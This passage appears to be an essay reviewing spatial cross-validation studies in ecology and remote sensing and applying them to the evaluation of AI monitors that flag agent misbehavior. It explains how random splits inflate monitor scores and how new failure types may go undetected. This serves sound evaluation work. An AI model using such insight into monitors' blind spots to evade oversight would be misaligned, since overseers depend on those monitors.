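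Like a block, a large buffer can force the model to extrapolate. To guard against this, Ploton and colleagues removed all training data within 150 kilometres of each candidate test pixel, then checked that the pixel's environmental and satellite values still fell within the range of the remaining data. If they didn't, they drew another pixel. This check would reject a mountain pixel if only lowland training data remained, but it would presumably miss an unusual combination of values that were each within range.

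### Coordinates in place of predictors

The falling curve has at least two possible explanations. The relationship between the predictors and biomass might be real but differ from region to region. Or there might be hardly any relationship, and the model might be using the predictors to locate each pixel and then estimating its biomass from that of its neighbours. Ploton and colleagues ran two diagnostics, and both favour the second explanation.

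In the first, they trained a random forest using only each pixel's geographic coordinates. Its R² and error were very similar to the full model's and changed with the buffer radius in much the same way. If the satellite and climate variables had contained much information about biomass beyond a pixel's location, the full model should have done better, at least at short distances.

For the second diagnostic, the team reversed the task and trained a model to predict a pixel's latitude and longitude from the satellite and environmental variables. With only 500 training pixels, the model's typical error was about 25 kilometres. Biomass is correlated over distances up to about 120 kilometres, so this is accurate enough to place a pixel within an area of correlated biomass. Many places have the same rainfall, but few also have the same temperature, altitude and reflectance, so together the variables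 indicate a pixel's approximate location.

Ecologists often check whether the residuals of such models, the differences between observed and predicted values, are spatially autocorrelated. If they are, the model has probably left out something important. This check would not have revealed the problem here, because the residuals from the random 10-fold split showed no spatial pattern.

Suppose that one patch of forest has 80 tonnes per hectare more than expected from its climate, because of a soil property missing from the data. Under a random split, every test pixel in the patch has training pixels around it, so the model learns to predict the extra 80 tonnes in that area and the residuals scatter around zero. If the researcher holds out the entire patch, the predictions are about 80 tonnes too low throughout. The nearby training pixels that inflate the score under a random split also remove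 the pattern from the residuals. Similarly, builders who examine a monitor's errors under a random split may find no cluster of missed transcripts from any one template, even if the monitor would miss most transcripts from a new template.

Ploton and colleagues also applied the coordinates-only test to a published global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The original model used 73 predictors and had an R² of 0.86 under random 10-fold cross-validation. A model given only coordinates reached 0.80. The score of 0.86 is therefore poor evidence that climate determines where nematodes live, because a model with no climate data nearly matched it. Climate may still determine this, since it varies with location.

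*Spatial dependence between training and test sets* (Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues, 2021) gives an even starker example, from a land-cover contest held at a machine-learning conference in 2017. Entrants had to classify pixels from a series of satellite images, and one of the two winning entries used only the pixels' coordinates. A follow-up by the French remote-sensing laboratory CESBIO, *Machine learning for land cover map production*, notes that this entry worked best when it used only the nearest training pixel. CESBIO then trained an ordinary random forest on the coordinates and classified 97.9% of the test pixels correctly, compared with about 90% using the image features. The contest's test pixels lay among its training pixels, so entrants could rank higher by ignoring the images.

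Builders could run a similar test on a monitor benchmark, though this is an inference from the spatial work. They would train a classifier to detect misbehavior using only each transcript's template, source dataset and generating model, not the agent's actions. If this classifier scored nearly as well as the monitor under a random split, the monitor's score would be weak evidence that it recognizes misbehavior. Builders could also try to predict the source dataset from the monitor's inputs. Researchers have already tried this form of the second diagnostic on safety detectors. Both tests can use existing transcripts.

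### Inflated scores with informative predictors

Ploton and colleagues' predictors contained very little information about biomass, so their result might not apply to models that have learned something useful. Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, studied a task with more informative data. They used drone images to identify tree species, which can be distinguished partly by the shape of their crowns and branches. A model that learns these shapes ought to work in other forests too.

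The researchers used a drone to photograph 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 metres by 100 metres, at a resolution of about one centimetre. They cut each site's image into about 1,500 tiles, roughly two and a half metres wide, and trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to assign every pixel to one of ten species.

They then scored the same trained network in two ways. The random test used the 20% of tiles that they had held back from the sites used for training, and the blocked test used tiles from seven other sites. Ploton and colleagues had to fit new models for each split, so their training data changed along with the test data. Here only the test data changed. The score was F1, which penalizes misses and false positives equally:

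F1 = TP / (TP + ½ × (FP + FN))

Compared with the blocked test, the random test overstated performance by 14.6% when the network had trained on images from 40 sites, by 17.7% with 25 sites, and by 27.9% with 10. The network had evidently learned something about tree species that transferred to new sites, but the random test still exaggerated how well it would do there.

Kattenborn and colleagues tried to shrink the gap with data augmentation, a standard technique. They flipped the training tiles and varied their brightness, contrast and saturation to make the network less sensitive to accidental details. The gap did not shrink significantly, and both scores fell. Flight date, flight time, tree density and species mix each explained at most 13% of the gap's variation across sites.

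Kattenborn and colleagues trained another network to compress each tile into 200 numbers, then plotted the similarity between tiles against the distance between them. Tiles less than 20 metres apart were the most alike, and some of them probably showed parts of the same tree. The curve flattened beyond 20 metres, but tiles from the same site were still more alike than tiles from different sites. The researchers suggest that flight conditions, such as light and season, contributed to this. A 20-metre buffer within each site would have left some dependence between tiles, so they treated each site as a block. For a monitor benchmark, the nearest equivalent of a flight may be a batch of transcripts that one team generated with one model and one set of tools. Removing only the closest near-copies would leave the other similarities within the batch.

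Keeping groups of related cases whole may not be enough either. Karasiak and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish coniferous from broadleaf forest in satellite images of Hérault, in southern France. They kept all the pixels from each forest stand, a continuous area of similar trees, on the same side of the split. Randomly dividing the 1,972 stands of each class into two halves gave 93.7% accuracy. Leaving out one stand of each class at a time gave 90.8%. When they also removed all training stands within about 20 kilometres of the test stands, accuracy fell to 82.1%. Blocking a monitor benchmark by template could still leave scores too high by a similar amount if templates for the same failure type resemble one another as neighbouring stands do.

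Karasiak and colleagues also varied the number of stands. As they added more, accuracy without a buffer kept rising, while accuracy with a buffer was roughly stable from about 50 stands onward. The additional stands filled the spaces between existing ones, so each test stand had closer neighbours in the training set. This raised the unbuffered score even though the model was hardly getting better at classifying distant forest.

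In the drone study, by contrast, the gap between the scores shrank as the training set grew. The two results are probably compatible, because Kattenborn and colleagues added entire new sites, which gave the network more variety, while Karasiak and colleagues added more stands in the same department. If monitor benchmarks behave similarly, adding transcripts from existing templates would raise the random-split score without making the monitor much better at catching new failure types. Adding failure types would be more likely to narrow the gap between the random and blocked scores.

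### How the samples are spread

Researchers who make global maps usually have to use existing field samples. *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models* (Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues) points out that these samples are often sparse and clustered. A model must therefore predict for large regions that have none. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports the scores that Ludwig's team obtained in 2023. R² was less than half as high under spatial (blocked) cross-validation as under random cross-validation, dropping from 0.46 to 0.19 for nematode abundance and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area, the area of a leaf relative to its dry weight.

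The random-split score of 0.46 for nematodes is far below the original map's score of 0.86. Scores from different studies of the same subject can evidently differ for reasons unrelated to blocking, so only a comparison within one study isolates the effect of the split.

Researchers can also respond to a large gap by changing the model. In *Global maps from local data*, Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022) kept only the predictors that helped with spatial prediction in three global models. The models then transferred better to unsampled regions, with no significant loss of quality where samples were dense. Monitor builders might similarly try removing inputs that help under a random split but not under a blocked one.

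*Impact of reference datasets and autocorrelation on classification accuracy* reports a smaller gap. In its classification of forest cover, random cross-validation overestimated accuracy by between 5% and 8%. The researchers had used aerial photographs to sample additional reference points around their field plots, so the data were clustered by design.

The gap was smaller still in a vegetation-mapping study by Lyons, Keith and colleagues (2018), *A comparison of resampling methods for remote sensing classification and accuracy assessment*. Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, lists it among several studies in which random and spatial cross-validation gave similar results and supported the same conclusions. He attributes this to the sampling. Lyons and colleagues mapped only 50 square kilometres and collected their data specifically for the study, using a sound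 sampling method that covered the whole area.

An invented example shows why coverage matters. If a field crew scatters 500 plots at random over 50 square kilometres, a typical plot and a typical point on the map are both about 160 metres from the nearest other plot, so predicting a held-out plot is about as hard as predicting any other point. If the crew instead puts the plots in ten dense patches, a held-out plot may be only 20 metres from its nearest neighbour, while a typical point on the map is about a kilometre from any plot. Random cross-validation then tests the model on plots 20 metres from their nearest neighbour, although most of the points it will have to predict are around a kilometre from any plot.

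Most monitor benchmarks probably resemble the second arrangement, with many transcripts from a few templates. A random sample of a company's own transcripts would be closer to the first, so splitting it randomly may give a fair test for failure types that already occur.

A small gap can also mean that the blocks are too small. Stock discusses a 2023 study by Valavi and colleagues in which random and spatial cross-validation ranked models similarly. The study used blocks 75 kilometres wide, so it tested extrapolation over comparatively short distances, and results over longer distances might have differed. Likewise, if templates are slight rewordings of one another, blocking by template will barely change a monitor's score, and the monitor's builders could wrongly conclude that it generalizes well.

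### Which score is closer to the truth

A clear gap between the random and blocked scores proves that the split matters, but not that the lower score is correct. Kattenborn and colleagues explicitly assume that the blocked test gives realistic performance when they calculate optimism. They add that their blocked test measures extrapolation to new places, not the accuracy of a map within the area the samples represent.

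The appropriate score for the African forests depends on the distance to the nearest sample. Ploton and colleagues used their buffered curve to assign an expected R² to every map pixel. Forest beside an inventoried concession gets about 0.5, and forest more than 100 kilometres from any inventory gets about zero. The map's overall accuracy depends on how much forest lies at each distance, so neither 0.53 nor 0.14 is necessarily correct. Blocked scores can also be too low, and Wadoux (2021) argues against any use of spatial cross-validation to assess map accuracy.

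To check their scores, Karasiak and colleagues applied the model trained on all the Hérault data to two neighbouring departments, Tarn and Aveyron, after removing reference samples there that were spatially correlated with those in Hérault. Accuracy was 80.4% in Tarn and 82.2% in Aveyron. The buffered estimate of 82.1% was within two percentage points of both results, while the random-split estimate was 11.5 to 13.3 points too high.

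This supports using the buffered score to forecast accuracy in new departments with the same dominant species. It doesn't establish the model's accuracy on unsampled stands inside Hérault. Many of those may be close to a training stand, so accuracy there could be closer to the 90.8% obtained by leaving out one stand of each class.

To run the equivalent check on a monitor, a researcher would wait for a failure type that nobody had recorded when the monitor was built, then compare the detection rate on it with the leave-one-type-out forecast. One new type would be a weak test because detection rates can vary widely between types. Stock notes that such independent data are rarely available even for environmental models, and without them a researcher cannot tell from the two scores alone how far either is from the true error.

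## Simulations in which the true error is known

In a simulation, researchers generate a landscape by computer or treat an existing map as the truth, so they know the right answer for every cell and always have independent data. They train a model on a sample of the cells, score it with each kind of split, and compare the scores with the model's actual error. By repeating this many times, they can also tell whether a method is systematically wrong or was only wrong by chance in one sample.

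Two simulations at the centre of the dispute seem to contradict each other. In one, random splits underestimated the error and blocked splits came close to it. In the other, random splits were often nearly right and blocked splits overestimated it. The results differ mostly because the two teams counted different things as the true error.

### Error on new landscapes

Roberts and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that studies had consistently found higher errors with blocks than with random folds, but few had checked whether the higher errors were closer to the true error. They therefore simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. In every landscape, the abundance of an imaginary species depended on four spatially autocorrelated environmental variables. The variables interacted, and disease could exclude the species.

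They trained random forests on each landscape and estimated the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. They estimated it using random folds, blocks of three sizes, and buffered leave-one-out. To get the true error, they applied the model from each landscape to the other 99 and averaged the results.

Random folds gave error estimates that were too low. Buffered leave-one-out came much closer to the true error, and so did large enough blocks. The agreement improved further when the researchers ignored test cells whose environmental conditions had no counterpart in the training data.

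The other 99 landscapes obeyed the same ecological rules but had different maps. If a model had learned that the species was abundant in the north-west corner of its own landscape, this did not help it predict abundance in the others. The true error in this simulation is therefore the error in a new place, which blocks and buffers are designed to estimate.

The choice of split also affects which model a researcher selects. In a second simulation, Roberts and colleagues invented 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a quadratic curve, and added random variation that was similar in closely related species. They fitted eight curves of increasing complexity, selected the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and repeated the whole exercise 100 times. The worst methods, including random folds and plain leave-one-out, found the right level of complexity in only 12–18% of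 runs and more often chose a curve that was too complex. The extra bends fitted the peculiarities of particular families of species, which lowered the cross-validated error because most test species had relatives in the training set with the same peculiarities.

Blocking by evolutionary distance performed well. The most successful method, at 60%, was a regression that explicitly models how related the species are, but its error estimates were still too optimistic. Blocks and sufficiently large buffers gave more reliable estimates. Builders who choose among monitors by their random-split scores may run a similar risk of picking the one that has learned the most about individual templates over a simpler one that transfers better.

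### Elk, Douglas-fir and needless extrapolation

Roberts and colleagues also analysed real data, for which the true error is unknown. They used satellite-tracking records of 43 female elk in Alberta to test a model of which parts of the landscape elk prefer to use. When they split each elk's recorded positions randomly and equally among five folds, the model appeared to perform outstandingly. When they instead kept all of each elk's positions in one fold, performance was notably lower and varied much more between folds.

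They then also kept elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold. Performance did not drop further, so elk that shared ground evidently behaved no more alike than other elk, and the individual animal was a large enough block. Monitor builders could look for the right block in the same way, by blocking by template, then by failure type, and checking whether the score falls again. If it does, one explanation is that templates for the same failure type share something that the monitor exploits.

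Another explanation is that the larger blocks made the task harder than it needs to be. Roberts and colleagues examined this with a model that predicts where Douglas-fir grows in western North America. Its residuals showed virtually no autocorrelation beyond about 220 kilometres, yet its AUC kept falling as the researchers moved the training data much farther away. Larger blocks forced the model to predict for less familiar climates, but this had only a moderate effect. They think a more likely reason is that competition, disease and local adaptation differ between distant regions, so what the model learned in one region doesn't hold in another.

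The blocked score is needlessly low for a forester who wants to map only the sampled regions. Roberts and colleagues therefore advise researchers to make blocks no larger than necessary and to represent the full range of conditions in every fold. They still consider slight pessimism a smaller problem than unwarranted confidence in a model. That judgement seems reasonable for monitors when a missed failure could be serious, but a score that is much too low could lead a company to discard a monitor that would have caught most of the misbehavior it encountered.

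### Error on the sampled landscape

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) used one landscape, a 928 by 1,642 kilometre rectangle of the Amazon basin, and treated an existing biomass map of it as the truth. The experiment needed only a realistic spatial pattern, so any errors in the map don't matter. At a resolution of one kilometre, the map provided about 1.5 million cells with known values.

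The researchers sampled 500 of these cells, trained a random forest with 28 environmental variables, and computed its true RMSE over the whole rectangle. They also estimated the RMSE with random folds, spatial folds, and buffered leave-one-out, using the same procedure as Ploton and colleagues and a radius of 350 kilometres. They repeated this 500 times each for evenly spaced, simple random and clustered sampling.

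Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the samples were evenly spaced or random, but underestimated the error when the samples were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and buffered leave-one-out did so severely in every design. Even with clustered samples, random folds gave estimates closer to the true error than the spatial methods did.

A rough calculation shows why the buffer did so badly. If 500 samples are scattered at random over an area of this size, an average point on the map is about 28 kilometres from the nearest sample. Buffered leave-one-out tests the model at least 350 kilometres from any training sample, but practically no point on such a map is that far from a sample. For a test cell near the middle of the rectangle, the buffer also removes about a quarter of the training data.

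Here the true error is the average over the landscape that supplied the samples, whereas Roberts and colleagues averaged over other landscapes, so both results can be correct. Wadoux and colleagues complain that some advocates of spatial cross-validation claim to validate a mapping model instead of a map but don't explain the difference. The simulated landscapes suggest that a map's error concerns one area, while a model's error concerns every area where somebody might apply the model. Similarly, a company might want to know how well its monitor detects the misbehavior its agents currently produce, or how well it would detect kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded.

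### Probability sampling

Wadoux and colleagues argue that the only sound way to validate a map is to collect a separate probability sample. In such a sample, every unit in the population (here, every cell of the map) has a nonzero chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for each unit selected. The researcher can then prove that the estimate is unbiased and calculate a valid confidence interval without assuming anything about spatial autocorrelation.

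Test cells in a probability sample can be next to training cells without doing harm, because on average the sample contains such cells in the same proportion as the map does. The random draw also makes any two test errors independent in the sense the statistics require, even when neighbouring cells are alike. In the Amazon experiment, a separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates with little variation, including for models trained on clustered data.

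A company could draw such a sample from the transcripts its agents have already produced, because it has a complete list of them and can choose the selection probabilities. But misbehavior may be rare. If one run in 1,000 involves misbehavior, a simple random sample of 2,000 transcripts will contain about two cases, far too few to estimate a detection rate. The company can make better use of its reviewers by sampling some transcripts more heavily than others.

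In an invented example, reviewers read every transcript the monitor flags and a random 1% of the rest. They find misbehavior in 30 of the flagged transcripts and two of the sampled ones. Each of those two represents 100 transcripts, so the monitor has missed an estimated 200 cases, and its detection rate is about 30/230, or 13%. The estimate of 200 is unbiased if the reviewers recognize misbehavior reliably, but it is very uncertain because it depends on only two transcripts.

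Future failures can't be sampled this way. A failure that no agent has yet committed has no chance of being selected today, so a sample of any size violates the first condition. The company couldn't draw failure types at random either, because that would require a complete list of possible types. A year from now, it could sample that year's transcripts to measure how well its monitor had performed, but it has to decide whether to rely on the monitor before then.

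### Matching the folds to the task

For researchers who have no probability sample, Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, proposed splitting the data according to where the model will be used. They aim to make the test points as far from the training points as the map's cells are from the samples, rather than as independent as possible.

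The method begins with two curves. The first gives the share of map cells that have a sample within each distance. For example, 30% of cells might have a sample within 10 kilometres and 80% within 50. The second gives the share of cross-validation test points that have a training point within each distance. If the samples are clustered, the second curve rises much faster, because nearly every test point has a close neighbour in the training set.

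CRAN's *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, a guide to the software, describes how the algorithm starts with plain leave-one-out and repeatedly compares the two curves. Where the cross-validation curve is higher than the map's, the algorithm removes training points near the test points until the curves match. The removal distance can differ between test points, for example five kilometres for one and 60 for another, whereas ordinary buffered leave-one-out uses one radius throughout. When the samples are random or evenly spaced, the algorithm leaves plain leave-one-out unchanged. According to its documentation, the *nndm* function, which runs the algorithm, keeps at least half of the training points in each round by default.

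Fitting one model per sample takes a long time when there are thousands of samples. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version that uses k folds. To measure how well the folds match the map, they calculate the area between the two curves, known as the Wasserstein distance:

W = ∫ |G_CV(r) − G_map(r)| dr

G_CV(r) is the share of test points with a training point within distance r, and G_map(r) is the share of map cells with a sample within r. Suppose four test points are 1, 1, 2 and 4 kilometres from their nearest training points, and four representative map cells are 5, 10, 15 and 30 kilometres from their nearest samples. Because the two sorted lists are the same length, W is the average absolute difference between them, or (4 + 9 + 13 + 26)/4 = 13 kilometres. Folds that put the test points 4, 9, 16 and 25 kilometres from their nearest training points would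 reduce W to 2 kilometres.

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Test whether the samples are significantly more clustered than the map requires. If not, use random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the samples by location, trying up to 100 different numbers of groups.
3. For each grouping, merge the groups into k folds, putting neighbouring groups in different folds.
4. Calculate W for every candidate and keep the folds with the lowest value.

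The folds resemble spatial blocks when there are a few large groups, and are closer to a random split when there are many small ones. Matching therefore sets the strength of blocking according to the data and the map.

*The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the k-fold version on a map of plant diversity. The map covers all of South America, but the vegetation surveys are clustered in a few areas. Random folds gave much better scores than matched folds. The matched-fold score is probably more realistic, because most of the continent is far from any survey site.

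In their 2024 study, Linnenbrink and colleagues invented a variable for the Iberian Peninsula, based on real climate data, so the true error was known. They placed 100 samples in five arrangements, including regular, random and strongly clustered ones. Matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five. Across many candidate folds, W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the true error, depending on the accuracy measure. With 4,000 strongly clustered samples, the k-fold version took 1.2 minutes and the leave-one-out version took 4.8 days.

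Matching was less successful in a second test, on forest biomass across Europe. W explained only 28% of the variation there, and the matched folds underestimated the error when samples were strongly clustered. The researchers suggest that differences in environmental conditions matter as well as distance. For strongly clustered samples in the Iberian test, dividing the data into two folds gave the closest match (the lowest W) but overestimated the error, probably because each model was trained on only about half the data.

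### From interpolation to extrapolation

In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment of Wadoux and colleagues with a wider range of sampling designs. They used the same biomass map and again trained random forests on 28 variables. They spread the samples at random over the whole area in the first design, left parts of the area uncovered in the second, biased design, and clustered the samples in the third. In the fourth, the model predicted a region separate from the one its samples came from. They ran each design 100 times.

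They treat these designs as points on a continuum and place each one by comparing the distances between neighbouring samples with the distances from the map's cells to the nearest sample, again using the Wasserstein distance. The value is small for random sampling and largest for the separate region. Clusters with a wide gap between them fall in between. A model that predicts in the gap is technically interpolating, since there are samples on every side, but it may do no better than in a new area.

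Random folds worked for random sampling. In the other designs, they tested the model at distances much shorter than those on the map and often gave errors that were too low. Spatial blocks severely overestimated the error when the samples were random or nearly random. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the random, biased and clustered designs. In the separate region, every form of cross-validation underestimated the error, including spatial blocks and matched folds.

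This result matters most for monitors, because it means that blocking does not guarantee a cautious score. Even if researchers hold out a distant part of the sampled region, its environmental conditions may still resemble the training data more than those of an unsampled region would. The estimates became more accurate when Linnenbrink and colleagues restricted them to the model's area of applicability, whose limit they set by how much the test points had differed from the training data during cross-validation. More demanding folds therefore give a lower score than random folds, but that score applies to a larger area.

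### Weighting the test errors

Distance is only one way in which test cases can differ from future ones. Brenning and Suesse correct for several differences at once by weighting the test errors. Because importance weights are hard to estimate directly, their target-weighted estimator requires only that the weighted test set match the target on a few chosen proportions:

Σ wᵢ × g(Tᵢ) = m, where Σ wᵢ = 1

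estimated risk = Σ wᵢ × Lᵢ

Here g(Tᵢ) records which classes test task i belongs to, such as "rural" or "more than 20 kilometres from a monitoring station". The list m gives the share of the target area in each class, wᵢ is the weight, and Lᵢ is the loss.

Suppose 60% of the test tasks are urban, but 10% of the map is. The algorithm multiplies the weights of urban tasks by 1/6 and those of rural tasks by 2.25. This may change the proportions of near and distant tasks, so it adjusts those next, then alternates between the two adjustments until both sets of proportions match the map's. Survey statisticians call this procedure raking and use it to make a sample of respondents resemble the population.

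Brenning and Suesse generate test tasks with buffers of many sizes to meet the coverage condition, which gives a broad mix of distances and conditions to weight. The weights, not the buffer sizes, determine how much each distance counts.

They tested the estimator on simulated square landscapes in which the variance of the random component was four times as high on one side as on the other. For each of 100 repetitions, they drew 200 observations at random, in ten clusters, or with a bias toward one side. They compared each estimate of the RMSE with the true error on a grid of 10,000 points, both for random forests and for a geostatistical model. The estimated errors were wrong in the following directions:

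| Sampling | Random folds | Spatial blocks | Distance-matched folds | Target weighting with buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About right | Too high | About right | About right |
| Clustered | Too low | Too high, but less so | About right | About right |
| Biased toward one side | Too low | Too high | Too low | About right |

Distance-matched folds failed under biased sampling because they correct only for distance, and the samples also came disproportionately from one side of the landscape. Estimating the importance weights directly worked as well as target weighting in these simulations, as long as it used the same buffered tasks. Success therefore depends on having test tasks that cover the target and weights that give them the right proportions, whether or not those weights come from raking.

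Weighting also makes the estimate depend on fewer observations. The simplest form of target weighting reduced the effective sample size from 200 to about 116 with clustered samples and 80 with biased ones. When Brenning and Suesse matched more variables in finer classes, it fell to about 26 and 38, respectively. The average bias hardly changed, so the extra detail made the weights less even without making the estimates more accurate.

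Their German air-pollution data show that a random split can also overestimate error. Target weighting gave errors about 15% to 35% lower than the other validation methods, including random folds. Pollution is more variable, and so harder to predict, in the urban areas where the stations are concentrated. Nobody knows the true error for this map, so the simulations are the main reason to trust the lower figure. After weighting, the effective sample size was only 63, out of 503 stations.

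Both matching and weighting require a description of the target, which a company can get only partly from its logs. Since most runs are presumably benign, weighting the benchmark by the tasks and tools in the logs should work reasonably well for estimating the false positive rate. The detection rate depends on the mix of misbehaving runs, which the company can't learn from its logs until somebody has found and labelled the misbehavior. If agents misbehave mainly in an uncommon kind of task, weighting by the overall mix of tasks could even make the estimate of the detection rate less accurate.

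### Where a new failure type lies

The simulations leave less room for disagreement than the papers' titles suggest. All sides accept that a probability sample from the target area is the best test. They also agree that random folds are suitable when the samples are spread at random over that area, but underestimate the error when the samples are clustered. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2017 that blocks can exaggerate the error of a model that only has to interpolate, and Wadoux and colleagues later demonstrated this.

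The two groups still disagree about what to do without a probability sample. Wadoux and colleagues reject spatial cross-validation entirely, but they did not test a model that had to predict a separate region. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend spatial methods for predicting a separate region and matched folds more generally. Their position is more relevant to a benchmark meant to forecast performance on unrecorded failure types, because the monitor will have no training transcripts of those types.

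Some new failure types are closer to the recorded ones than others. If a benchmark contains five ways of gaming a test, a sixth may resemble them closely, much as a gap between clusters of plots resembles the forest around it. Leave-one-type-out would then be a fair test, perhaps slightly pessimistic, since the deployed monitor trains on all five types and each test version on only four. A failure that depends on an ability earlier agents lacked is further from the recorded types, more like the separate region in the Amazon. By analogy, even a leave-one-type-out score would probably be too optimistic for it.

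The difference may depend on whether new types are exchangeable with old ones. Roberts and colleagues generated all 100 landscapes by the same process, so each new landscape was exchangeable with the one that supplied the training data, and blocked scores were close to the truth. The separate region in the Amazon had its own conditions, and blocked scores were too optimistic. Builders have no transcripts of an unrecorded type, so they can't measure how far it is from their training data, and therefore can't use matching to find out which of these situations they are in.

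Researchers could run a similar experiment on recorded failure types. With a benchmark of 40 types, a researcher could draw 12 at random, build a monitor from them, and use leave-one-type-out to forecast its detection rate on new types. The other 28 types would provide the true rate, and the researcher could repeat this hundreds of times with different draws. Random draws make the types exchangeable by design, so this would test the method under favourable conditions. For a harder test, the researcher could build the monitor from the 12 types recorded first and compare the forecast with the detection rate on the 28 recorded later.

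## Evidence on how to choose the blocks

A benchmark builder who holds out blocks must also choose their size and shape, the number of folds, and which blocks share a fold. Several teams have varied these choices while keeping the data fixed. Block size matters much more than the other choices, mainly because it sets the distance between test and training cases. But even a split that estimates a model's error fairly well can rank a worse model above a better one.

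### Block size in the Baltic Sea

Stock tested blocks on the task of mapping chlorophyll (a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water) from the colour of the sea in satellite images. Ships can measure chlorophyll directly, but only along the routes of research cruises. Stock kept the places and dates of 2,728 real ship measurements but replaced the values with synthetic ones, a weighted average of a computer simulation (60%) and an existing satellite map (40%). Because the synthetic values covered the whole Baltic Sea, he could calculate any model's true error.

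He then drew 2,000 random datasets from these points, always taking whole cruises, to imitate the way oceanographic databases grow. The software could not create the larger blocks in some of the small datasets, so he excluded those and kept 1,426, with 200 to 1,500 observations each. He trained three models on every dataset:

- a linear regression on one ratio of colour bands
- a random forest that used this ratio and the separate bands
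- a random forest that also used map coordinates, which he included as a worst case because coordinates let a model memorize local patterns

The true error came from more than 380,000 points spread at random over the sea and the years 2003 to 2019. The linear regression had the lowest error in nearly all datasets. Ten-fold random cross-validation underestimated every model's error. It understated the linear model's RMSE by 5% and the coordinate forest's absolute percentage difference, which is error relative to the true value, by 54%.

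Stock compared this with square and hexagonal blocks from 2 to 300 kilometres wide, in five or ten folds. He assigned blocks to folds randomly, in a regular sequence, or in a two-fold checkerboard pattern. He also drew three sets of blocks by hand, using the Baltic's recognized subbasins and north–south bands of 80 and 200 kilometres.

Block size had by far the largest effect. Among blocks at least 200 kilometres wide, hexagons understated the plain forest's percentage error by 25% on average and squares by 24%. Ten folds were slightly better than five, and regular or checkerboard assignment was slightly better than random. Large blocks made the error estimates less optimistic, but the estimates were often still too low, and the RMSE estimates were sometimes too high.

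Whole subbasins worked best overall, although well-chosen automatic blocks gave better percentage errors for the two models without coordinates. Stock's explanation is that subbasins best reflected the data and the purpose of the map. Some parts of the Baltic have few ship measurements, so a model that maps the whole sea has to predict for areas with little training data. By analogy, failure types defined by a person may make better blocks for a monitor than equal-sized clusters of transcripts, if the monitor's task is to catch new types.

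### How much separation is enough

To measure the separation directly, Mahoney and colleagues rebuilt the 100 simulated landscapes of Roberts and colleagues and tried many combinations of block size and buffer. They again used a model's error on the other 99 landscapes as its true error. They counted an estimate as successful if it fell within the middle 90% of the true errors.

Random folds succeeded 2% of the time. The best combination, blocks each covering a ninth of the map with a buffer 24% as wide as the map, succeeded 61% of the time. Clusters with a buffer did almost as well. The best settings for each spatial method put the centre of the test area roughly 25% to 41% of the map's width away from the training data. The outcome's autocorrelation range averaged about 25% of the map's width, so it looks more like a minimum distance than an ideal one. Dividing the map into only two blocks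 overstated the error because it removed too much training data.

Buffered leave-one-out substantially underestimated the error. Even with a buffer almost half as wide as the map, its average estimate was 0.52, against a true RMSE of 0.72. This is surprising because Roberts and colleagues had found that it came close to the truth on very similar landscapes. The way the errors were averaged may explain part of the gap. The RMSE of a single test cell is the size of its error, so averaging over single-cell folds gives the mean absolute error, which is about 80% of the RMSE when errors are normally distributed. Correcting for this would raise 0.52 to about 0.66. Monitor builders face a related choice between averaging the detection rates of all failure types and calculating one rate from the pooled transcripts, and they should report which they did.

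To find the autocorrelation range in the first place, Stock tried both variograms and correlograms. The variograms of his satellite data were still rising at 500 kilometres, so they indicated that the blocks should be large but not how large. The correlograms dropped sharply over the first 100 kilometres and levelled off near 200 kilometres for three of the colour bands and near 300 for the other two. Each point on a correlogram is a correlation for pairs of places about a distance h apart:

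r(h) = average of (zᵢ − z̄)(zⱼ − z̄) over those pairs / variance of z

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the values at the two places, and z̄ is the overall mean. Stock averaged the curves over 100 randomly chosen days.

Researchers disagree about which values to put into this formula. Roberts and colleagues recommend blocks larger than the range of the model's residuals, but this requires fitting a model first, and a flexible model can fit the pattern so that it doesn't show in the residuals. Stock therefore used the predictors instead. Mahoney and colleagues found that the range of the outcome was a good guide.

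The corresponding calculation for a monitor could compare errors by group instead of by distance. Suppose a builder scores transcripts under a blocked split and finds that the monitor's errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a template, 0.25 between templates of the same failure type, and 0.02 between types. Blocking by template would leave much of the dependence between training and test data, while blocking by type would remove nearly all of it. The errors should come from a blocked split because a random split can hide such patterns, as it did in the African forest data.

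### Blocks of similar conditions

Places can also be grouped by their conditions. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) compared the two approaches on records of the field gentian, a flowering plant, in Norway and Sweden. They trained models on records from 2003–2018 and tested them on records from 1994–2002. They used four algorithms with 120 settings each, and compared every cross-validated AUC with the AUC on the earlier period.

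The blockCV software estimated the autocorrelation range at about 422 kilometres, so the researchers tried blocks of that size, as well as smaller and larger ones. For the environmental blocks, they clustered the records by climate, soil and elevation. For the final model, they compared keeping the one from the last round of cross-validation, which was not trained on the last fold, with retraining on all the data using the chosen settings.

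The table gives the average gap between the two AUCs, and the rank correlation, which is 1 if cross-validation puts the settings in the same order as the later test and −1 if it reverses that order.

| Folds | Gap, last-round model | Gap, retrained model | Rank correlation, last-round model | Rank correlation, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.112 | 0.104 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
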